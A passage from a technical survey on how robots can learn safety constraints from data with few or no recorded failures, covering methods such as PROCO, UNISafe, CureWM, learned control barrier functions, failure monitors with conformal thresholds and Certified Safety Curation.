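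The failure follows from how FISOR estimates feasibility. Each recorded step has a hazard value $h$, which is negative if the step is safe and positive if it is a violation. FISOR then estimates the worst hazard value that the agent can't avoid after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. A state counts as feasible if its best action has an estimate of zero or less. Suppose $h$ is −1 for safe steps and 25 for violations, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A state eleven steps before an unavoidable crash, such as the car 8 m from the wall, then scores $-1 + 0.99^{11} \times 26 \approx 22$, so it is infeasible. If the dataset has no violations, every $h$ is −1 and the formula's only solution is −1 everywhere, so the car at 8 m gets the same score as a parked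 one.

When every state is marked feasible, FISOR only maximises reward. Xue and colleagues show this on a task where a four-legged robot earns reward by running around a circle and must not cross a boundary on either side. FISOR did not identify which recorded states were nearly unsafe, and under its policy the robot ran out of the recorded area and across the boundaries. Behaviour cloning doesn't maximise reward, which may be why its average cost was less than half of FISOR's.

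DSRL's data with the violations deleted may be a harder test than a record of careful driving, because it still contains the reckless driving that led up to each violation.

### A written rule and generated violations

Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, adds unsafe examples to the data of an existing method such as FISOR. It works in five steps:

1. A person describes the constraint and the meaning of each observation in plain words. A large language model turns the description into a short program, the cost function, which returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The prompt asks for a cautious function that also flags states close to a violation.
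2. PROCO runs this function on up to 100 real unsafe steps and on the safe-only dataset. The function passes if it flags all the unsafe steps and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. Otherwise the language model receives these figures and revises the function, up to a limit of ten queries.
3. Seven neural networks learn from the record to predict the next state. The best five become the dynamics model.
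4. PROCO draws 50,000 recorded states, takes the current policy's action in each with some random noise, and predicts the next state. It repeats this ten times. If the cost function flags the prediction of any of the five networks, the step counts as a violation. PROCO discards the other predictions.
5. The hazard estimate learns from these generated violations and from the recorded steps, which PROCO relabels with the cautious cost function. The reward estimate and the policy still learn only from recorded steps.

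In one task, a robot has to push a box while staying at least 0.3 m from hazards and not touching pillars. Its observations include radar readings in 16 directions, with a reading of $(3-d)/3$ for an object $d$ metres away. The language model's first function flagged hazards within 0.3 m and pillars within 0.45 m, which marked 2% of the safe steps as unsafe. PROCO's checks showed that this was too few, so the next version extended the distances to 0.6 m and 0.75 m. That flagged 40%, which was too many, and the final version used 0.45 m and 0.6 m.

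PROCO predicts only one step ahead, so it can generate violations only from recorded states next to the danger zone. The formula for $Q_h$ then passes the high hazard value backwards along the recorded trajectories to earlier states from which the data contains no way out. The cautious margin helps because some recorded states lie inside it.

Longer predictions would reach further, but their errors accumulate. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hazard estimate of an infeasible state. If the violation is $t$ steps away, model error lowers this bound by

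$$\gamma^{t}\, t\, K\, \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the model's error per step and $K$ measures how much the average hazard value can differ between similar sets of states. A wider danger zone reduces $t$ and therefore the effect of the error.

### What the rule and the model contribute

With PROCO, FISOR stayed within budget on 15 of the 17 tasks, CAPS on 12 and LSPC on 8. FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60 and its reward from 0.50 to 0.14.

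The fall in reward is partly misleading because FISOR earned much of the 0.50 by breaking the constraint. FISOR trained on real violations is a fairer comparison. On the nine tasks that both papers cover, it earned a reward of 0.33 and PROCO earned about 0.15, with similar costs. Training on generated violations therefore gave about the same average safety as training on real ones, but less than half the reward.

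Seven of the 15 policies within budget hardly do their task, earning less than 0.1 on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward in the dataset. Meeting the budget still allowed violations, and only two tasks had none. On three others, the policies used 0.93 to 0.99 of the budget, and results varied enough between training runs that some runs probably exceeded it.

Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part of PROCO at a time, using FISOR as the underlying method:

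| Version | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No dynamics model, only relabelled steps | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No relabelling of recorded steps | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in the policy's actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No request for a cautious function | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks or feedback on the function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Generated steps also train the reward estimate and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |

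The second row suggests that most of the reduction in cost comes from the written rule. Relabelling the recorded steps with the cautious function, without generating any violations, cut the average cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Adding the dynamics model then brought many nearly safe tasks within budget, raising the total from seven to 15.

The checks mattered about as much as the request for caution. With no revisions of the function, the average cost was 1.45. Allowing one revision lowered it only to 1.35, but allowing five lowered it to 0.90 and ten to 0.60. The choice of language model also had some effect. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same cost, while DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97. All three models are now old, and newer ones may need fewer revisions.

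Predicting five steps ahead instead of one raised the average cost to 4.41. Nearly all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 6.18. On the speed-limit tasks it rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Xue and colleagues attribute this difference to the dynamics model, which predicts a robot's own speed well but is less accurate for navigation. Designers can measure prediction error on held-out safe data before choosing how far ahead to predict, but this doesn't measure the error inside the danger zone.

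Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO can't make a method less safe by lowering its hazard estimates, but a policy can still become less safe for other reasons. On the speed-limit task for a two-legged walker, LSPC's violations went from zero to 2.08 times the budget when PROCO was added, and CAPS's went from 0.39 to 2.83 times the budget.

PROCO's advantage shrinks slowly as real violations become available. Xue and colleagues put back 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the unsafe data. With 10%, FISOR alone still had an average cost of about 7 in each of three random draws, while PROCO's was about 0.75. The choice became a trade-off only with all the unsafe data, when PROCO was safer but earned less reward. PROCO's cost rose moderately as they added violations, probably because the policy also copied some of the unsafe actions.

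### Someone has to know the rule

PROCO still uses some real unsafe data. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe steps for each task to check the cost function, and the two-legged walker shows why such steps are useful. Its speed limit was 2.34, and the language model wrote a function that flagged speeds within 5% of the limit. The function missed two of the 100 real violations because the observation gives the speed at the end of a time step, and the robot can exceed the limit during the step and slow down before it ends. Nothing in the written description indicated this. A 10% margin still missed one violation, and the final version used 15%.

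It is unclear how well PROCO would work without the 100 steps. The version without checks also dropped the test on safe data, so its cost of 1.45 doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

A hundred steps is also a small sample. Even if the function caught all of them, it could still miss up to about 3% of violations, or more if the steps came from only a few accidents.

The larger requirement is that somebody must be able to describe the hazard, and the difficulty of doing so was one reason for learning safety from recordings. In these experiments, the description was nearly the exact rule, including the numerical distance or speed limit. The test therefore shows that a learner can use a known rule without many recorded violations, but not that a language model can work out a rule from a vague warning such as "be careful with knives".

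Every quantity in the rule must also be available, directly or indirectly, from the observations. A robot that can't sense what it is holding can't apply a rule about cast-iron pots. Xue and colleagues limit PROCO to numeric observations because language models that accept images could not write accurate enough cost functions. They also note that an expert could write the function by hand, so the language model mainly saves labour.

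Low-cost training data that still includes some violations seems to be far more useful than data with none. FOCAL stayed within budget when trained on the lowest-cost fifth of three speed-limit datasets. At one unit of cost per violating step, those trajectories still contained about 4,700 violations for AntVelocity, 5,400 for HalfCheetah and 8,500 for Hopper. FISOR exceeded the budget at least threefold on all three tasks when trained on data with no violations. The comparison is loose because the two methods differ.

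A hazard estimate can be unreliable even when the training data contain many violations. On three other tasks, FOCAL trained on the full data, and its hazard check classified as feasible between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that came before or during a violation. Xue and colleagues report that PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when FISOR trained on real violations classified it as unsafe. This is encouraging, but FISOR's classifications are also learned estimates and may have missed similar hazards.

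### Why learned models fail where violations happen

A dynamics model trained on safe data is least accurate in unsafe states, where accuracy matters most, because the data contains no examples of them. Its errors there also tend to underestimate the danger.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden zones. A world model is a dynamics model that compresses camera images into vectors and predicts how the vectors change. When they used the model to predict a drive into that zone, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. The network had learned to produce images like those in its training data, which all showed the car outside the zone. A learner that plans with this model would treat driving into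 the zone as harmless.

A simple argument shows why successful demonstrations may not teach a model what bad actions do. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, consider a dataset in which the demonstrator always takes the same action $\pi(x)$ in situation $x$. Take any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action. The model

$$g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

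ignores the action completely and fits the data equally well. With safe-only data, an even simpler model that always predicts "safe" fits perfectly. This doesn't prove that a trained network will ignore actions, since it may learn from similar situations in which the demonstrator acted differently.

Large video models often make this mistake. In one case described in *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, the instruction said that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a convincing video of a clean lift. Xu and colleagues found the same bias in a released model for simulated household tasks, which gave a success-like score to 79% of the action sequences that had failed when they ran them.

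*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) fine-tuned a video model only on successful demonstrations, yet the model still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. Its earlier training may have included similar motions. The examples show that the model can generate failures, but not how often it does so when the real robot would fail, which a designer needs to know.

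Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, creates unsafe examples from the model's uncertain predictions. It trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, UNISafe treats the predicted step as a violation, without anyone having to describe the hazard. It sets the threshold on held-out recordings so that it seldom flags familiar behaviour.

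In a test with the simulated car, UNISafe was trained on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden area. It recognised 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. The result also depends on the training data covering most of the safe area, so that the unfamiliar states are nearly the same as the unsafe ones. With narrower coverage, the method would reject many safe states.

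Recorded failures still helped in a harder simulated task, where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A safety filter checked each action and replaced it if the predicted hazard was too high. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
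| Successful runs only, unfamiliar steps count as unsafe | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Recorded failures, unfamiliarity ignored | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe, with both | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter without failure data did slightly better than the one that learned from failures but relied on its model everywhere. Combining the two approaches reduced failures further, to one run in five, mostly by turning would-be failures into runs where the robot didn't finish.

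### Causing failures on purpose

Some failures do so little damage that they can be caused deliberately with a real robot. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu et al.) describes CureWM, a method that does this systematically. It takes a successful demonstration and changes the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object too early, at several levels of severity. The robot then carries out each version, and the outcome is used as the label. The model can then train on several actions from the same starting point with different results, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

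On the simulated tasks, the main model gave success-like scores to 30% of failing sequences, down from about 80%. The average over four training runs was 38%. The main model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%. On a group of longer tasks, it still did no better than chance at telling success from failure.

They then tried the method on a physical arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The training data was 90 failed runs, 24 runs that succeeded despite a tilted wrist and 31 normal demonstrations. In two tests with 15 failing sequences each, a model trained only on normal demonstrations predicted something closer to success in 27 of 30 cases. With CureWM, this fell to ten. Three people judged the predicted videos from the first test without knowing which model had made them. They counted eight of the 15 videos as successes for the model before the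 failure training, and none for CureWM. The results didn't establish that training on failures with the cup improves predictions for a cube, so a designer may have to stage failures again for each kind of object.

Staged failures may be more useful than unstaged ones. Xu and colleagues trained one simulated model on 140 failures from its own policy and another on 140 staged ones, with the same number of successes. The average gap between the scores for successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. However, the test favoured staged failures because it consisted of failures staged the same way.

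Better predictions also didn't make the robot better at its tasks. In one simulated kitchen, training on failed grasps improved the predictions but reduced the number of drawers the robot opened from 28 to 17 out of 30. This suggests that training the policy and the hazard model on the same failures can harm the policy. PROCO avoids this problem by not training the policy on generated steps.

Other real-robot experiments use staged failures to train a safety filter. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used hand-labelled images of spilled sweets to train a filter that stops a robot from spilling them when it lifts an open bag. The filter worked with a human operator and with learned policies, and its tests included unfamiliar bags and backgrounds. Seo and colleagues used a tower of Jenga blocks, with 480 successful runs, 150 runs without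 contact and 90 failed runs. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. It fell less often with UNISafe than with the older type of filter, which relied on its model's predictions in unfamiliar situations.

Images can also replace a written description. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter that receives, while the robot is in use, an image of the situation to avoid. During training, any image from the dataset can serve as the hazard, so the filter learns to avoid whatever resembles the image it is given. This could help when a hazard is easy to photograph but hard to describe. The filter still relies on a world model that correctly predicts how the robot would get into that situation.

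These are the most direct measurements on real hardware, but they cover only small hazards (spilled sweets, fallen blocks and dropped cups). The experiments involved no vehicles and no people in the robot's way. A fast car is harder in at least one respect, because a bad decision may take seconds to become a crash, and PROCO's models failed at long predictions. Staging is also limited, since a team can drive at a foam obstacle on a closed track but can't stage a collision with a pedestrian.

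### Simulated failures, near misses and interventions

Simulators can generate failures that nobody would stage in reality. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, trained a robot world model on simulated manipulation failures. Its error in predicting how objects move fell by 28% overall and 35% for unseen objects, and its error in predicting how the results of two different actions diverge fell by 43%. The researchers found that the model also needed successful examples, because failed contact taught it how objects respond to a push, while successful holding taught it that an object stays in the gripper.

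However, somebody has to program the hazard into the simulator. A driving simulator whose tyres never lose grip will never produce a skid. Written rules have the same weakness, although one accurate simulation of friction can produce many kinds of skid that nobody thought to list.

Small amounts of real data can correct some of the difference between simulation and reality. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) first trains a video model on 35,000 simulated recordings of successes and failures from 23 tasks. It then adapts the model to each new simulated or real task with roughly 50 successes and 50 near-successes, in which the robot fails by a small distance. Because these look very similar to successes, the model has to learn the small differences in position that decide the outcome. Near misses in driving could help a hazard model in the same way, since a car that passes a cyclist with 20 cm to spare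 looks much like one that hits the cyclist. But a near miss is still a safe outcome, so a simulator or dynamics model has to replay the event with a slightly later turn or a higher speed to create an unsafe example.

Marking the last few steps before each supervisor stop as unsafe gives a method like FISOR the positive hazard values it lacks, but some stops will have been unnecessary. Replaying each one in a simulator, with the robot's original command instead of the stop, would help to separate real dangers from false alarms.

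Interventions can also corrupt the dynamics model. Xue and colleagues mention that people may move the robot or change its surroundings to prevent a collision. If the recording doesn't include the person's push as a separate input, the model will attribute the movement to the robot's action and learn that a robot heading for an obstacle drifts back to safety, much like the simulated car that jumped out of the forbidden zone. Designers should cut the intervention steps from the model's training data but keep the moment of the intervention as a label.

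## Staying close to recorded behaviour instead

A designer who can neither collect nor create unsafe examples can still treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe. The robot may repeat the recorded behaviour with small variations, but must stop or turn back when it meets anything else. The designer has to decide how much variation to allow and what the robot does when it reaches that limit.

### Boxes around the demonstrations

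A one-class classifier learns from examples of a single class and rejects whatever looks different. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) use a decision tree as the classifier so that people can read its rules. They describe each recorded step by features such as speed and distance to a hazard. For each feature, the method estimates where the recorded values are dense and cuts the range into intervals around the peaks in density. It splits the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division, then repeats the process within each interval. The resulting boxes contain the demonstrations, and the method forbids everything outside them.

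In the introductory example, demonstrators cross a square by going right along the bottom and then up the right-hand side. The tree encloses their routes in two boxes that form an L, and turns the space outside into six rules. A policy then trains in a simulator, with a cost of 1 for each step that breaks a rule. The method deletes rules that the policy almost never breaks, because the areas they forbid offer little reward. The one rule left in the example forbids the area that a shortcut would cross. The tree can be built without knowing the demonstrators' goal, but training the policy and deleting rules both need live practice.

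Baert and colleagues' own example contradicts their argument that the boxes form a convex set, in which the midpoint between two safe points is also safe. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both inside the L, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is in the forbidden area. The rules may still work, but the convexity argument can't guarantee it.

They tested the method on two simulated robots that had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. On the goal task, the simpler robot earned a reward of 13.9 at a cost of 27.9 with rules from demonstrations of the same task. With rules from the pushing task, its cost fell to 4.5, but its reward fell to 0.5. Rules from the goal task raised the cost of pushing from 26 to 55. The robot had to avoid hazards in both tasks, so the rules evidently also captured how the demonstrators happened to move in each.

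Rules learned from human driving on German motorways show the same problem. Simulated cars trained with them collided less often and left the road less often than cars trained with a hand-designed reward. But one rule forbids speeds below 20.67, presumably in metres per second (about 74 km/h), so a car braking for a stationary queue would break it. Another rule pushes a car out of the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is clear, which Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable.

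### Control barrier functions

Boxes show where the demonstrators went, but not whether a robot near the edge can stay inside. A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the robot may approach the edge. It is a function $B(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and for which every state in the set offers some action $u$ with

$$\dot B(s,u) \ge -k\,B(s)$$

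Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. The inequality allows $B$ to fall quickly far from the edge, but not to fall at all at the edge, where $B = 0$. A safety filter built on $B$ replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

For the car approaching the wall, a suitable $B$ is the distance left over after full braking, $d - v^2/(2a)$. With $k = 1$ per second, a speed of 10 m/s and a braking limit of 5 m/s², the filter works as follows:

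| Distance to the wall | $B$ | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | Accelerating at up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | Holding speed or braking |
| 14 m | 4 | Braking at 3 m/s² or more |
| 12 m | 2 | Braking at 4 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 | Full braking only |
| 8 m | −2 | Nothing the car can do (it would need 6 m/s²) |

The designer knew the formula for $B$ here. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to learn $B$ from safe demonstrations when the system's dynamics are known. Their method looks for a smooth function that meets three conditions:

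- $B$ is clearly positive at the recorded states, except those close to the edge of the data.
- $B$ is clearly negative at points in a thin layer around the data.
- The recorded action in each recorded state satisfies the inequality with some room to spare.

The layer takes the place of recorded failures. Nobody has to visit it, because a computer can sample points there and label them unsafe.

The method checks these conditions only at sampled points, so the proof requires a limit on how much $B$ can change between them. If $B$ is at most $-\gamma$ at a sample and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $B$ is negative everywhere within $\gamma/L$ of that sample. Every point in the layer must therefore lie closer than $\gamma/L$ to a sample. In a two-dimensional test, $\gamma$ was 0.3 and every point was within 0.033 of a sample, so $L$ had to stay below 9. The recorded actions had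 a margin of 0.01 and a spacing of 0.017, which limited the corresponding slope to 0.6. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as does the number of grid cells described earlier.

The smoothness limit also shrinks the learned safe set. $B$ can't drop suddenly from positive to negative, so some recorded states near the edge are no longer counted as safe. In the two-dimensional test, the learned safe set was a ring with about half the area of the region around the data. The true safe set was everything with both coordinates below 1, including the hole in the ring. As a partial remedy, Robey and colleagues suggest putting no artificial unsafe points in an enclosed area that the system can leave only through the learned safe set.

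They also learned two barrier functions for a pair of simulated aircraft, one from an automatic controller's flights and one from people playing a web-based game. Both functions prevented collisions from every starting position tested, though the ordinary controller would have let the aircraft collide. However, this test did not rely on demonstrations alone, because the unsafe samples came from the known minimum distance between the aircraft. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to camera images in a driving simulator, but it requires designers to put bounds on the errors of their models.

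Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, removed the need for known dynamics. Their method compresses camera images into short vectors and learns how these change. To create unsafe examples, it samples random actions in a recorded state, keeps those to which a behaviour-cloned policy assigns low likelihood, predicts the state each would lead to one step ahead, and labels those states unsafe. This depends on the cloned policy's likelihoods, and PARROT's likelihoods were a poor guide to danger.

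Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a car in a corridor with four corners. The unfiltered controllers headed straight for a target or simply drove forward. "Intervention" in the table is the total squared change the filter made to the commands.

| Filter | Room, time in violation | Room, intervention | Corridor, time in collision | Corridor, intervention |
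|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Unlikely actions blocked, strictest setting | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Uncertain predictions blocked, strictest setting | 43.9% | 150 | 78.7% | 29 |

The barrier function was safer than the other two filters, and it changed the commands much less than the filter that blocked unlikely actions. That filter checks only whether the current action is familiar, while the barrier function also limits how fast the car may approach the edge of the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two filters, because they let the original command through whenever none of 200 random actions passed their check. Castañeda and colleagues give no guarantee for their method, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at the sampled points.

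### Detecting failures from successful runs

A monitor that only raises an alarm is simpler to build than a filter because it doesn't have to find a safer action. It needs a score for how unfamiliar the situation is and a threshold. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful demonstrations and sets its threshold using successful runs of the trained policy. The most reliable score used a flow to map each camera observation onto a bell curve and measured how far from the centre it landed.

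The tests of FAIL-Detect measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots when the best-performing score was used for each test. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a designer would have to choose the score in advance.

Newer results are better, at least on narrow tasks. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on successful demonstrations to predict the camera view four steps later, given the robot's commands. Their monitor scores how improbable the actual view is, so it can detect a needle slipping from the gripper even when the commands look normal.

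With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of 320 failures across four surgical tasks, two of them on a real robot. It raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs (2.5%), although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 8.7%. The same method with a fixed camera caught only 46.2% of failures. Most of the failures were staged, and the wrist-camera monitor caught 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced by itself.

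The alarm came on average one second after a failure began. This may be soon enough to save a dropped needle, but a car at 10 m/s travels 10 m in that time.

### False alarms per step and per run

A threshold that accepts 95% of safe steps sounds lenient, but a run has many steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a safe run of 100 steps is

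$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

At ten steps a second, the threshold would interrupt almost every ten-second drive. To interrupt only 5% of these drives, it would have to accept 99.95% of safe steps.

Real alarms aren't independent, because neighbouring steps show almost the same scene. An odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger several in a row. If alarms come in bursts of ten steps, a 5% rate per step means one burst in every two runs on average, and about 39% of runs would have at least one. If all the alarms fell in a few very unusual runs, as few as 5% of runs would be affected. The rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will stop.

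Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem. Huang and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of these. If a new successful run is like the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, however the alarms cluster. This is a form of conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from held-out examples. FAIL-Detect also calibrates on whole runs, but its threshold varies over time, so the score can rise without triggering an alarm at moments when it normally rises, such as when the gripper touches an object.

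UNISafe, the filter that treats a world model's uncertain predictions as violations, uses a looser version. Seo and colleagues ignore a chosen share of the highest scores in each run before comparing runs. This makes the threshold less sensitive to noise, but a familiar run can still contain alarms. If they ignore 5%, a 100-step run can have five alarms without breaking the guarantee.

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A filter can break this assumption because, as *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out, steering the robot away from danger may lead it into situations that the calibration runs don't contain. The change can be large. In the task where a robot arm pulls a block from a stack, UNISafe replaced the policy's action in 38% of steps, compared with 14% for the version trained only on successful runs.

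### The guarantee that needs unsafe examples

Limiting a monitor's false alarms does not limit how many failures it misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a guarantee on detection would require failed runs as well as successful ones. Conformal prediction can provide this guarantee, but limiting the chance of a miss to 2% requires at least 49 unsafe examples. A designer who trained the monitor without unsafe examples therefore still needs some to certify how reliably it detects failures.

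Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how conservative such a guarantee can make a filter. The hazards were labelled, so the filters did not depend on unfamiliarity. In a simulated maze, a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block that changed position. The filters checked each action using a compressed version of the camera images and the ball's motion. Each filter accepted about 2% of all hazards.

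| Input to the filter | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 100% | 72% |
| World model's compressed state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 16% to 19% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's compressed state left out the block, although the block was visible in the images. A filter using that state therefore had to give the same result whether or not the block was in the ball's path. It rejected many safe actions and still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, although the overall figure was only 2%. A monitor based on unfamiliarity would probably have the same weakness, because an object missing from the compressed state can't make a scene look unfamiliar. The separate encoder largely solved the problem, but it needed safety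 labels. Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment and one world model.

### Safe but unfamiliar, familiar but doomed

Treating novelty as danger can cause both false alarms and missed dangers. The FAIL-Detect experiments show that a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation and still set off the alarm. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues gave a green towel to robots that had learned to wipe up a spill with white and grey ones. In another test, they crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold and put a spatula beside it. With alarm thresholds set from familiar runs, most methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new setting helped, but collecting those runs requires letting the robot work there without a reliable monitor. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

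A one-class learner excludes everything unfamiliar, which is a serious drawback for skills because they are meant for new tasks. A robot that stops whenever it picks up a new object is safe but not very useful. Much of this caution is also unnecessary, since Massiani and colleagues showed that a constraint only has to exclude the dangerous actions its policy would choose. The learner excludes more than that because it can't identify those actions.

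The opposite error occurs when the dataset contains safe-but-infeasible states, which are not yet failures but lead unavoidably to failure. Castañeda and colleagues assume that their dataset contains none, and they collected the corridor data by hand to make sure. Logs with last-moment interventions do contain such states, and a one-class learner will count them as safe. More frequent interventions make these states more common in the logs, so the learner will rate them as more typical.

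A barrier function that meets all of Robey and colleagues' conditions rules out this mistake, because the system must be able to stay in its safe set indefinitely. However, their proof assumes known dynamics, and training a neural network only penalises violations of the conditions, so a designer has to check afterwards that the conditions hold. A simpler precaution is to remove the steps before each intervention, going back as far as the robot's stopping time.

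## Auditing the dataset and testing the policy

Removing the steps before each intervention works only if the log marks the interventions. A designer who inherits a log may not know what else it contains, but can find out by auditing it before training. The trained policy still needs to be tested, because a policy can behave badly even when it learned from clean data.

### Counting separate events

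The easiest audit is to count the violations in the log. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) used a log with none, which recorded a simulated four-legged robot walking for 200 seconds (10,000 steps) without falling. Singh trained neural networks on this log to predict the robot's motion, then used the networks as simulators to train walking policies. The robot fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in these learned simulators, but under the same policies it fell in all 80 test episodes in a separate physics simulator.

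Overlapping trajectories can inflate the count just as neighbouring steps of one accident do, so an audit should count separate events. At one point, Singh treated 3,200 overlapping trajectories as independent, although they came from only four separate trajectories. The worst 5% accounted for 93% of the total prediction error, and all of that error came from two short stretches of data that the analysis had sampled repeatedly.

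### How Certified Safety Curation selects data

Counting is harder when nobody has labelled the log. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, audit such a log by sampling. They call a trajectory unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, and they look for a part of the dataset in which at most 25% of trajectories are unsafe. The method has five steps:

1. A labeller compares 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips and picks the safer clip in each pair.
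2. Neural networks learn from the comparisons to rate how safe each state is. A trajectory's score is the average rating of its states.
3. The labeller looks at 200 trajectories drawn at random from the dataset and records one bit for each: over budget or not.
4. A statistical test uses these bits to check the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores. If they pass, it checks the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed.
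5. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the selection.

If even the top 15% fails, the procedure clones a fallback selection and reports it as uncertified. The fallback's size is a cautious estimate of the safe share of the dataset. For example, if 60 of the 200 labelled trajectories are safe, the fallback keeps about the top 26% rather than 30%.

The method keeps or drops whole trajectories because a policy cloned from mostly safe steps may still rarely complete a safe run. Haroon and Fleming show this with a corridor in which the state records only how many steps have passed. Suppose a fifth of the recorded runs come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest from someone who acts safely at each step with probability 0.7. Then 76% of the recorded actions at each step are safe. A policy that matches this rate completes ten steps safely with probability $0.76^{10}$, or 6%, although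 22% of the recorded runs were safe throughout. Cloning only the fully safe runs gives a policy that always acts safely.

Giving safe actions more weight helps, but longer runs need more weight. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, a policy trained by weighting individual steps according to their exact costs had an average cost of 235, against a budget of 20.

### The calibration test

The test asks how likely such a clean sample would be if the selection just missed the target. If $m$ labelled trajectories fall inside the selection, $k$ of them are unsafe and the target share is $\alpha$, this probability is approximately

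$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\, \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{m-i}$$

The selection passes if the result is at most 10%. Haroon and Fleming use an exact version that accounts for the dataset's finite size, but the binomial formula is close enough to show how the test behaves. Of 200 random labels, about 30 fall in the top 15%.

| Labels in the selection | Unsafe among them | Target | Chance of so clean a sample | Result |
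|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 25% | 9.8% | Pass |
| 30 | 5 | 25% | 20.3% | No certificate |
| 7 | 0 | 25% | 13.3% | No certificate |
| 9 | 0 | 25% | 7.5% | Pass |
| 30 | 0 | 5% | 21.5% | No certificate |
| 45 | 0 | 5% | 9.9% | Pass |

With 30 labels, the selection passes only if at most four of the 30 trajectories (13%) are unsafe, so the sample's unsafe rate has to be much lower than the target. With seven labels, it can't pass even if all seven trajectories are safe.

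A stricter target needs many more labels. A 5% target needs at least 45 clean labels in the selection, so 30 are too few. The selection is the top 15%, so getting 45 labels into it takes about 300 in all. A 1% target would need 230 clean labels in the selection, or roughly 1,500 in all.

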